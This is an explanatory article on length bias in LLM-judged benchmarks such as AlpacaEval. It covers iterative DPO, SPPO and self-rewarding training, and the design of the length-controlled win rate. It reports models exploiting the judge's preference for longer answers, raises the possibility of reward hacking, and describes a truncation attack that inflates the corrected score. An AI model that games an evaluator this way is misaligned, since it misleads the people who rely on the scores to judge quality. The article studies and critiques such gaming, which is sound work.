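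The researchers also used AlpacaEval's comparison prompt to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 used the prompt to compare the model's answers with the previous checkpoint's on 253 instructions, separate from the 805 in the test. An AI judge with the test's own prompt had therefore already helped select the models that went on to the leaderboard.

### The human evaluation

To check GPT-4's verdicts against human judgments, Yuan and colleagues drew 50 instructions at random from their own test set of 256. For each instruction, they paired each iteration's answer with one from a baseline model trained only on the 3,200 seed answers, which gave 150 pairs. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority vote decided the result.

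Later iterations beat the baseline by wider margins. GPT-4 ranked the iterations in the same order on the full test set. It preferred iteration 2 to the baseline in 49.2% of comparisons and the baseline in 14.5%. For iteration 3, the figures were 62.5% and 9.8%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

A few people and GPT-4 ranked the iterations alike, but this is weak evidence that the longer answers were better. The annotators were the researchers themselves, and with 50 instructions, a single win rate has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. The models' names were hidden, but annotators could still see how long each answer was. Human raters also tend to favor the longer of two answers, so people and GPT-4 could both have been responding to length. The study didn't compare answers of similar length, which would have helped to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

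Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary and note that length may have contributed to the gains. They leave open whether reward hacking, meaning high rewards for answers that aren't better, can occur in their set-up, since one language model supplies the training reward and another assigns the final score.

### The PairRM route

The company Snorkel AI reached a higher score with a model one-tenth the size. It started from Mistral 7B Instruct and took only the prompts from UltraFeedback. In each round, the current model wrote five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, PairRM ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. After three rounds, the model had a raw win rate of 30.22, third place on the leaderboard at the time.

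Snorkel AI also submitted a second result, for which it changed nothing in the model. At test time the model wrote 16 answers to each instruction, PairRM picked the best, and only that answer went to the judge. This best-of-16 sampling raised the score to 34.86 and the rank to second. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, list scores and lengths that make it possible to separate the two effects:

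| | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 14.72 | 1,676 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, best of 16 | 17.94 | 1,529 |
| Snorkel AI's model | 30.22 | 2,736 |
| Snorkel AI's model, best of 16 | 34.86 | 2,616 |

Training added 15.5 points, and best-of-16 sampling added another 4.6. All of the added length came from training. When PairRM selected among 16 answers from the same model, the selected answers were slightly shorter on average than ordinary ones. If PairRM strongly favored length, they would have been longer, so DPO itself probably contributed to the growth, as expected from a loss that sums over tokens. The evidence isn't conclusive, because DPO also learns from the lowest-ranked answer. If the lowest-ranked answers were even shorter than the selected ones, the training pairs would still have favored length.

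Snorkel AI (2024) announced on January 24 that it ranked second, behind GPT-4 Turbo, "with only an open-source 7B parameter model". That rank depended on sampling 16 answers to each prompt and using PairRM to choose one. The model ranked third when it generated a single answer, which is how someone who downloaded it would normally use it.

Snorkel AI was more cautious in the model card, writing that AlpacaEval does not capture the full range of a model's abilities but suits the goal of matching general human preferences. It also noted that the judge favors longer answers, that PairRM might share this bias, and that the resulting length could be one reason for the model's high rank. The card lists length control as future work.

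Contextual AI then trained the same Mistral model on Snorkel AI's published data, using KTO instead of DPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. Training took three passes, one over each part of the dataset, with the model from the previous pass as the reference. The answers in the data came from Snorkel AI's rounds, so Contextual AI's model generated none of its own training examples. It still scored 33.23, three points more than Snorkel AI's model scored without best-of-16 sampling, and on March 6, 2024, it ranked second among the entries the maintainers had verified. Both 7B models did worse when the leaderboard began correcting for length later that month.

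### Why each round adds to the last

In DPO, the reference model limits how far training can move a model. Iterative training usually replaces the reference after each round, so the limit moves along with the model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_T$ the model after $T$ rounds, the total change in an answer's log-probability is the sum of the changes in each round:

$$\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)}$$

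The loss in round three uses only the model from round two as its reference, and nothing in it pulls the answers back toward their original length. Under the closed form behind DPO, an ideal round multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. Three ideal rounds with the same reward therefore multiply it by $e^{3r(x,y)/\beta}$ before rescaling, the same as a single round with $\beta$ at a third of its value. Park and colleagues had found that lower values of $\beta$ give longer answers.

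Iterative training could in principle correct the drift toward longer answers, because it supplies labels on the model's new, longer answers, which a single round on fixed pairs lacks. These labels help only if the scorer penalizes overlong answers. If it gives the longer of two answers a higher score at every length the model has reached so far, each round increases the average length further.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* that iterative DPO makes answers more verbose as it improves them, a pitfall that is more serious over several rounds than in one. Their model, Storm-7B, started from OpenChat 3.5, a chat model based on Mistral 7B. In the first round, it trained on the two top-ranked answers to each prompt in Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. In the next two rounds, it wrote two answers to each prompt,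 and a 34-billion-parameter reward model, Starling-RM-34B, chose between them. The researchers removed prompts that overlapped with AlpacaEval's.

To limit response length, they added R-DPO's length term to the loss in each later round, with $\alpha$ at 0.02 per token and the previous round's model as the reference. They took their target length from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, where most top models averaged about 2,000 characters, and applied no penalty in the first round because Storm-7B had not yet exceeded that length.

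The researchers compared the final model with one trained for the same three rounds without the penalty. The table also includes results from a single round of DPO.

| | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 1,376 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| One round of DPO | 29.6 | 30.4 | – | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 45.5 | 57.6 | about 5,600 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
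| Three rounds with penalty | 50.5 | 50.3 | 2,045 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

(The paper's text gives 12% as the length-controlled win rate without the penalty. Its results table has 45.5, and 12 is the gap between that figure and the raw win rate.)

Ranked by raw win rate, the model without the penalty would have finished more than seven points ahead of Storm-7B and well ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, whose score is 50 by definition. Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning in the answers of the model without the penalty. In one verbose example, it answered a question about why the moon is visible during the day with six numbered reasons, including lunar eclipses and solstices, and falsely stated that the moon is always in the sky during the day.

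With the penalty, the final model's answers were almost exactly as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, so length cannot explain the tie. The judge's other preferences may still have contributed, because the training signal came from a model closely related to the judge. GPT-4 ranked the data for the first round, and Starling-RM-34B was trained on those same rankings.

One round of DPO raised the score on Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts than AlpacaEval, from 13.0 to 22.1. Two more rounds with the length penalty added 21 points to the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, but the Arena-Hard score slipped to 20.7. Accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. Scores on MT-Bench and a standard truthfulness test improved, but most of the gain from the extra rounds was specific to AlpacaEval.

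### SPPO

The SPPO method of Wu and colleagues has no length penalty. They describe preference training as a game between two copies of a model, in which each copy's payoff is the probability that its answer beats the other's. Each round moves the model toward answers that win more often against its current ones, as judged by PairRM.

The practical difference from DPO lies in the loss. DPO only widens the gap between the two implicit rewards, and it can do so by making the rejected answer less likely while the preferred one barely changes. For a pair with a clear winner, SPPO sets a separate target for each answer:

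$$\mathcal{L}_{SPPO} = \left(\hat{r}_w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\hat{r}_l + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $\hat{r}_w$ and $\hat{r}_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. The loss is lowest when $\hat{r}_w = 1/2$ and $\hat{r}_l = -1/2$, so the preferred answer has to become more likely in absolute terms, not just relative to the rejected one.

Wu and colleagues used the same Mistral model, prompts and PairRM as Snorkel AI. They also ran iterative versions of DPO and of IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two rewards. The starting model had an LC win rate of 17.1%, a raw win rate of 14.7% and an average length of 1,676 characters.

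| | Round | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 23.8 | 20.4 | 1,723 |
| | 2 | 24.2 | 24.5 | 2,028 |
| | 3 | 22.3 | 23.4 | 2,189 |
| IPO | 1 | 23.8 | 20.8 | 1,693 |
| | 2 | 21.1 | 23.4 | 2,660 |
| | 3 | 20.1 | 22.5 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 1 | 24.8 | 23.5 | 1,855 |
| | 2 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 2,019 |
| | 3 | 28.5 | 31.0 | 2,163 |

Later rounds of DPO and IPO raised the raw win rate and answer length, but the length-controlled (LC) win rate ended lower than it was after round one, so a researcher who looked only at the raw score would have kept training. SPPO improved on both scores in every round. Its answers were about as long as the DPO run's by the end, so length does not explain its lead. Three rounds of SPPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct raised the LC win rate from 22.9 to 38.8, while answers grew by only 9%, from 1,899 to 2,066 characters.

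It is harder to say how much of SPPO's lead comes from its loss function. Snorkel AI's model and Wu and colleagues' third DPO round used nominally the same recipe, yet their raw win rates were 30.2 and 23.4, a gap nearly as large as SPPO's lead over that DPO run. SPPO led Snorkel AI's model by less than one point on raw win rate and by two on LC win rate, with answers about a fifth shorter. The two models were nearly equal on MT-Bench (7.59 and 7.58), where the Mistral model had already scored 7.51 before this training, but SPPO was ahead on Arena-Hard, 23.3 to 20.7. Wu and colleagues did keep AlpacaEval out of the tuning by choosing settings based on PairRM's judgments on held-out UltraFeedback prompts.

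### Meta-Rewarding and later tests of self-rewarding

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta and two universities, addressed two weaknesses of self-rewarding training. Answers grew longer in every round, and the judge got no training after the seed data. In the new method, the model still writes and judges answers, but it also acts as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own gradings of the same answer. The better and worse gradings form preference pairs that train the judge.

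The length control changes which answers go into a pair. Suppose the best of seven answers scores 4.8 and the worst 3.8. A parameter $\rho$ sets how much of this range counts as a tie at each end. With $\rho$ at 0.4, the shortest answer scoring between 4.4 and 4.8 becomes the preferred one, and the longest answer scoring between 3.8 and 4.2 becomes the rejected one. With $\rho$ at 0, the method picks the answers with the highest and lowest scores.

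Four rounds of training raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's LC win rate from 22.9% to 39.4%, while the average answer grew by only about 100 characters, to 2,003. Much of this gain did not depend on the meta-judge, since ordinary self-rewarding training with the same length control reached 35.5% at 2,005 characters. On Arena-Hard, training with the meta-judge scored 29.1% and ordinary self-rewarding training scored 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

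A test of $\rho$ shows how sensitive the raw win rate was to small changes in length. In the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding training, the researchers compared two settings:

| | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 0$ (no length control) | 34.7 | 36.1 | 2,063 |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 35.8 | 32.0 | 1,806 |

Length control made answers 12% shorter, which lowered the raw win rate by four points and raised the LC win rate by one, so a group competing on the raw score would have turned length control off.

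After two rounds of judge training, the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The meta-judge chose the grading with the higher score in 98% of cases, up from 63% a round earlier. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the improvement did not last through the later rounds.

External reward models did not always help. When the researchers used Starling-RM-34B to choose the pairs in the first round, the LC win rate was 24.6, slightly lower than before that round. They suspect length bias. Storm-7B was trained successfully with the same reward model, but its training began from a different model and included an explicit length penalty in the later rounds.

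Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, reran the original method on Mistral 7B to test whether the model's explicit grading of answers agrees with the implicit reward that DPO gives it. On new pairs, the two disagreed 49.5% of the time in the first iteration and 52.5% in the third, about the rate expected by chance. They also disagreed on about 48% to 50% of the pairs the model had just trained on. DPO's implicit reward usually stays close to the labels it learned from, so this disagreement means that the updated model's grades often contradicted the labels assigned one round earlier. Labels this unstable probably carry little information about quality. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that the model's grading improves less than expected because nothing in training supervises it directly. Their own version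 trains only on pairs where the grading and the implicit reward agree, and it penalizes length in the model's preferences. They report that it improved the length-controlled win rate by 14% and did better than the original method.

The 70B model in the original study was probably a better judge than a 7B model, and its labels may have been more stable. But small models can also gain from grading themselves. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, ordinary self-rewarding training with length control raised an 8B model's length-controlled win rate from 25.5 to 35.5 over four rounds, while its answers stayed near 2,000 characters. Meta had already given that model extensive preference training, and the experiment averaged 11 gradings per answer, while Yuan and colleagues averaged three. Yuan and colleagues reported only the raw win rate, so it is unknown whether the original recipe also raised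 the length-controlled one.

### "The chattiness paradox"

By spring 2024, Nathan Lambert, who trained open models himself, thought the field had gone too far. In *How RLHF works, part 2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he complained that researchers were mostly using preference training to raise scores on AlpacaEval and similar tests, without a proportional improvement on Chatbot Arena, which is harder to game. He called this "the chattiness paradox". Methods such as DPO improve models, typically by a few points on automatic tests, but many groups pushed them until their scores were meaningless.

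His examples were Self-Rewarding Language Models, the two Mistral models from Snorkel AI and Contextual AI, and Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative method that used GPT-4 to score training answers. He saw a common pattern in the Mistral models: a reward model filters the data, training repeats on synthetic answers, and the scores are "too good to be true". He thought no amount of preference training could make a 7B model of that period better than GPT-4. He also found it telling that many of the highest-scoring papers had not produced models that people kept using.

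Lambert did not object to length itself. He cited Starling Beta, which another group had trained from OpenChat with a reward model and PPO, as an example of handling the trade-off well. Its answers also became longer, but it rose ten places in Chatbot Arena, so human voters evidently found the extra text useful.

The post gives no Arena results for the models it criticizes, so its complaint about them rests on Lambert's experience and on how implausible their scores looked. The experiments with Storm-7B, SPPO and Meta-Rewarding support the part of the complaint about length. They also show that some iterative methods kept improving after length was under control, at least as scored by the same automatic judge.

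Lambert doubted that length correction had solved the problem. In mid-2024 he wrote in Interconnects that online DPO, which trains on newly generated answers, had not yet led to meaningfully better open models. His team's PPO models scored well on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, but he described them as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

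## The length-controlled win rate and how much of the gains it kept

AlpacaEval's maintainers introduced the length correction that Lambert doubted. Snorkel AI, one of the companies that lost most from it, had opened an issue in the project's code repository asking for scores that took length into account, according to its *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024). Several people proposed formulas. In March 2024 the maintainers switched the leaderboard to the length-controlled (LC) win rate, and in April Dubois and colleagues published the method and its tests.

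The LC win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer a model's answers if each were as long as the baseline's. Nobody can observe this directly, because the judge only reads the answers the model wrote. Dubois and colleagues therefore treat it as a causal inference problem, in which a model affects the judge's verdict directly, through the quality of its answers, and indirectly, through their length. Statisticians call the direct effect with length held fixed a controlled direct effect, and they commonly estimate it with a regression.

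### The regression

For each model $m$ and baseline $b$, a logistic regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer $z_m$ to the baseline's answer $z_b$ on instruction $x$:

$$q(y=1) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh(d_x)}_{\text{length}}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and the model term corresponds to the difference in rewards. This term is positive if the model is better than the baseline overall.

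The length term divides $d_x$, the difference in length between the two answers, by the standard deviation of that difference, then uses $\tanh$ to map the result to a value between −1 and 1. A gap of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, a gap of two becomes 0.96, and larger gaps add little more, because Dubois and colleagues expect extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how closely the verdicts on this model follow length.

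In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is how difficult an instruction is for the baseline, which may, for example, be much better at coding than at other tasks. The factor $\psi_m - \psi_b$ sets how strongly the tested model's results depend on that difficulty. The term accounts for some of the variation between instructions, which makes the other estimates more precise, though it does not involve length.

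To get the LC win rate, the software sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all 805 instructions:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

Suppose $\phi$ is 1 and a model is as good as the baseline, so the model and instruction terms are zero. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the regression predicts a preference of $\sigma(0.76)$, or 68%. A test of such answers would give a raw win rate of 68 and an LC win rate of 50. If the answers were one standard deviation shorter, the raw win rate would be 32 and the LC win rate would still be 50. Now suppose the model is worse than the baseline, with a model term of −0.5, and its answers are again one standard deviation longer. Its raw win rate is about 57, so it appears to beat the baseline, but its LC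 win rate is 38.

Like the raw win rate, the LC win rate is symmetric, so a model compared with itself scores 50. Once fitted against one baseline, the regression can also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard.

A joint regression over all models first estimates the 805 instruction difficulties, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at one. The software then holds those difficulties constant and fits the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so a new submission does not change other models' scores.

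Because each model is fit separately, $\phi$ depends on how that model's results vary from instruction to instruction. If a model writes more on topics it knows well, the regression will attribute some of the effect of that knowledge to length. If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, the $\tanh$ is close to 1 on almost every instruction, and the regression can hardly separate the length term from the model term. The version of Storm-7B trained without a length penalty may be an example of this second problem, since its LC win rate stayed high although its answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

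### Testing the correction

Dubois and colleagues first tested how much a prompt alone could change the score. They asked six models to answer in as much detail as possible, or as concisely as possible without leaving out necessary information, and compared the results with the models' ordinary answers.

| | Concise: raw | Concise: LC | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: LC | Detailed: raw | Detailed: LC |
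|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The range shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 11 to less than one for Mixtral. The range changed much less for the other models. It fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2 for the June version of GPT-4, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their LC scores are higher than their raw scores, though, so the same range is smaller relative to the score. The paper's summary measure, the standard deviation across the three prompts relative to the score, fell from 25% to 10%. The *AlpacaEval* documentation gives the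 change as about 21% to 6%.

A concise answer can leave out things a reader would want. Some of the win rate's remaining sensitivity to length is therefore probably legitimate, and a correction that removed all of it would go too far.

The same table allows a rough check on the equal-length estimate. Claude 2.1's ordinary answers had an LC win rate of 25.3, and its detailed answers had a raw win rate of 24.4. For Mixtral, the two figures are 23.7 and 24.6. But they are 30.2 and 23.2 for the June version of GPT-4, and 19.3 and 12.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These two models' detailed answers may still have been shorter than the baseline's, which would account for part of the gap. Even so, a model that writes short answers gets credit for longer ones it did not write, on the assumption that they would have been just as good.

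Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the LC win rate. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, with 1 meaning an identical order. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on resampled data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the difference, just short of significance at the usual 5% threshold. These models predate the use of the LC score as a target, and the correlation later fell.

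LMSYS, which operates Chatbot Arena, doubted that Spearman correlation was the right measure. Its *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) points out that the correlation ignores the uncertainty in each ranking, so a test can score well without reliably separating the top models. On a measure that accounts for confidence intervals, the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval agreed with the Arena 81.2% of the time, compared with 26.1% for MT-Bench and 89.1% for Arena-Hard. LMSYS had an interest in this measure because Arena-Hard was its own new test, but AlpacaEval still scored well above MT-Bench.

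### An attack by truncation, and rival formulas

Anyone who knows the formula can try to exploit it. Dubois and colleagues cut almost all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge rejected the shortened answers, and the raw win rate was 3.7. But because the model won when its answers were of normal length and lost when they were tiny, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted good results at equal length, giving an LC win rate of 25.9.

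To defend against this attack, the maintainers added a weak penalty on large values of $\phi$, so the regression now attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only to explain what remains. With the penalty, the truncated answers scored 12.2, which is no longer a good result but is still more than three times their raw score. The scores of ordinary models hardly changed.

The paper also compares the regression with two simpler corrections that people had suggested. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one on instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one on instructions where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

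| | Points gained by truncation | Variation with verbosity prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |

Length balancing is easy to exploit because a few long, good answers can make up half of the score. Length normalization did surprisingly well and was more robust to truncation than the regression. The maintainers chose the regression because it did better on the other two measures and its result can still be read as a win rate.

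### The new ranking

The change reordered the top of the leaderboard. These are some of the entries from March 19, 2024:

| | Length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| GPT-4 | 1,365 | 23.6 | 38.1 | +8 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
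| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Snorkel AI, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Contextual AI | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | −8 |
| Yi 34B Chat with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | −8 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2 | 28.2 | +9 |

The three entries that relied on PairRM fell from second, third and fourth to tenth, eleventh and twelfth. By April 9, newer models had pushed Snorkel AI's entry down to twelfth. Snorkel AI attributed most of its fall to the new formula and said it cared more about helping the field than about staying at the top.

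Dubois and colleagues note that proprietary models mostly gained and that the biggest losses in rank were among open models that had gone through RLHF. They consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's length bias. The gains are weaker evidence of this than the losses, because most models write shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo and the correction usually raises the scores of such models. In a July 2024 table of 41 models, archived in *What is AlpacaEval?*, a reference page by the software vendor Klu, only four models have a raw win rate higher than their LC win rate. The open model Qwen1.5 72B Chat gained ten points.

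Even after the correction, Snorkel AI's 7-billion-parameter entry finished above Claude 2 and within 0.2 points of the June version of GPT-4. Lambert had thought such scores were too good to be true, and length explains only part of them.

### The share of the gains that remained

To estimate how much of a training gain survived, one can divide the gain in LC win rate by the gain in raw win rate:

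$$\text{share kept} = \frac{LC_{\text{after}} - LC_{\text{before}}}{raw_{\text{after}} - raw_{\text{before}}}$$

This requires both scores for the starting model. According to their model cards, Snorkel AI's *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO* and Contextual AI's model both started from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. Meng and colleagues report that this model has a raw win rate of 14.7 and an LC win rate of 17.1.

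Snorkel AI's best-of-16 entry gained 20.2 points on the raw score and 12.9 on the LC score, so 64% of the gain remained after length control. Contextual AI's model gained 18.5 and 12.6 points, so 68% remained. Percentage points are harder to gain at some levels of the scale than at others, but the same calculation in log-odds, the regression's unit, gives the same percentages.

Snorkel AI's result includes picking the best of 16 answers. Without that step, its LC win rate was about two points below SPPO's 28.5, so roughly 60% of the gain from training alone remained after length control. About three quarters of the gain from the sampling step remained, as expected, because that step did not lengthen the answers.

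In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, which started from the same Mistral model, the share kept fell with every round of training:

| | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 118% | 72% | 60% |
| IPO | 110% | 46% | 38% |
| SPPO | 88% | 76% | 70% |

A share above 100% means the LC win rate rose by more than the raw win rate. In these runs, length therefore accounted for little or none of the improvement after one round, but more than half after three rounds of IPO.

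Meng and colleagues trained the same Mistral model once with each of nine losses, and their results vary almost as widely:

| | Gain in raw win rate | Gain in LC win rate | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | 9.8 | 10.2 | 104% |
| DPO | 10.2 | 9.7 | 95% |
| KTO | 8.9 | 7.4 | 83% |
| RRHF | 10.1 | 8.2 | 81% |
| SimPO | 20.1 | 15.0 | 75% |
| ORPO | 10.2 | 7.4 | 73% |
| SLiC-HF | 9.9 | 7.0 | 71% |
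| IPO | 5.6 | 3.2 | 57% |
| CPO | 14.1 | 6.7 | 48% |

CPO had the second-largest gain on the raw score but the second-smallest on the LC score. A group choosing between these methods in early 2024, when the leaderboard still used the raw score, would have preferred CPO to DPO. A few months later, it would have preferred DPO.

A model can also improve while its answers get shorter. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, its average answer shrank slightly, from 1,899 characters to 1,837 with DPO and 1,825 with SimPO. Its LC win rate rose more than its raw win rate, by 14.3 points compared with 12.6 for DPO and by 18.7 compared with 15.2 for SimPO. With SimPO, Gemma 2 9B's answers grew from 1,571 to 1,833 characters, and its LC gain was 77% of its raw gain of 27.8 points.

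No single figure describes how much of its gains preference optimization kept. Most single rounds of training from the Mistral model kept at least 70% of their gain, while repeated rounds without length control kept less. The remaining gain is not necessarily an improvement in quality, because the LC win rate removes only an estimated effect of length. The judge's bias toward certain formats and toward text like its own still affects the score.

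### AdapAlpaca

*AdapAlpaca*, a variant of the test from *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compares answers of similar length, whereas a regression can only estimate what would happen at equal length. To provide the reference answers, GPT-4 Turbo answered the 805 instructions five more times, with target lengths of up to 200 words, 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares each tested answer with the reference answer from the same length range.

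The design comes from a theory about why long answers win. The researchers divide the quality of an answer $z$, as a judge $e$ perceives it, into two parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

Here $D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, but not on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information the answer carries given the instruction, which tends to grow with length. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy.

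To test desirability, the researchers prompted GPT-4 Turbo to write answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, while keeping the information mass about the same. These answers all had win rates well below 50% against its ordinary answers. Prompts for logical and relevant answers raised the win rate. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate also fell below 50%. To test information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers and put no conditions on desirability. The detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones.

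So the judge favors longer answers mainly because they have more content, and padding can hurt an answer more than it helps. The benefit of length also has a limit. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers, which average 364 words, rises from 20.7 when its answers average 146 words to 71.2 at 708 words, then drops to 67.0 at 913.

The researchers used AdapAlpaca to measure how much DPO had improved Tülu 2, a family of open chat models. DPO had also lengthened the models' answers by about 40% to 45%.

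| | AlpacaEval: before DPO | After DPO | Gain | AdapAlpaca: before DPO | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | 3.60 | 8.33 | 4.73 | 5.84 | 9.04 | 3.20 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 4.35 | 10.82 | 6.47 | 8.07 | 13.17 | 5.10 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 7.34 | 15.67 | 8.33 | 10.94 | 17.90 | 6.96 |

Measured in percentage points, 68%, 79% and 84% of the gain remained at matched length. These shares depend more on the unit than they did for the Mistral models, because all the scores are low and the starting scores on the two tests differ. DPO multiplied the 7B model's odds of winning by 2.4 on AlpacaEval and by 1.6 on AdapAlpaca. Measured in log-odds, the shares are 53%, 56% and 67%. In both units, at least half of the gain remained, and the largest model kept the largest share.

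The matching is fairly coarse. Before DPO, the Tülu models' answers averaged between 184 and 204 words, close to the boundary between the two lowest ranges. An answer of 195 words is compared with references averaging 146 words, while one of 205 words is compared with references averaging 355. The researchers also caution that asking a model for a fixed length can change the quality of its writing, so the five sets of reference answers may not be equally good for their length.

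### Whether equal length is the right comparison

The LC win rate assumes that length should not count, a choice that no data can settle. Dubois and colleagues list this as a simplifying assumption. The maintainers knew that their human raters also preferred longer answers, but the *AlpacaEval* documentation suggests that this preference may reflect how they collected the ratings more than what people want.

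A human study in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* casts some doubt on that. Twenty-five people who work with language models compared GPT-4 Turbo's concise and detailed answers with its ordinary ones. They also judged answers written under a "Quality Enhancement" prompt, which asks for rich detail, relevance and logic.

| GPT-4 Turbo's answers | Human win rate | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
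|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Quality Enhancement | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw win rate was closer to the human win rate in all three cases, and in all six when the researchers repeated the study with Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. They conclude that adjusting for length after the fact is unreliable. With AdapAlpaca's length-matched references, the judge and the human raters differed by only about one point.

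The comparison is not quite fair to the LC win rate, because the raters judged the full detailed answers, while the LC win rate estimates what the verdict would be without the difference in length. The disagreement shows that people shared the judge's preference for detail in these comparisons. It leaves open whether a ranking of models should include that preference, since any user can get more detail by asking for it. The Quality Enhancement prompt raised the raw win rate by 14 to 22 points for four different models without any training, about as much as three rounds of DPO had added to Snorkel AI's model. The LC win rate removed all of the prompt's gain for GPT-4 Turbo and most of it for the Llama and Qwen models, but kept about 60% of the gain from Snorkel AI's training. It therefore seems to separate a change in prompting from a change in the model, though imperfectly.

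People don't always prefer longer answers, either. One instruction in the study was to decide whether a tweet calling someone an idiot is offensive. The judge preferred an answer of roughly 600 words to a reference about a third as long, but the human raters chose the reference.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from researchers at Meta and New York University, takes the objection further, arguing that many requests have no right length to correct toward. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or preparing a document. Correcting for length relative to GPT-4 Turbo uses that model's answers as the standard for all of them.

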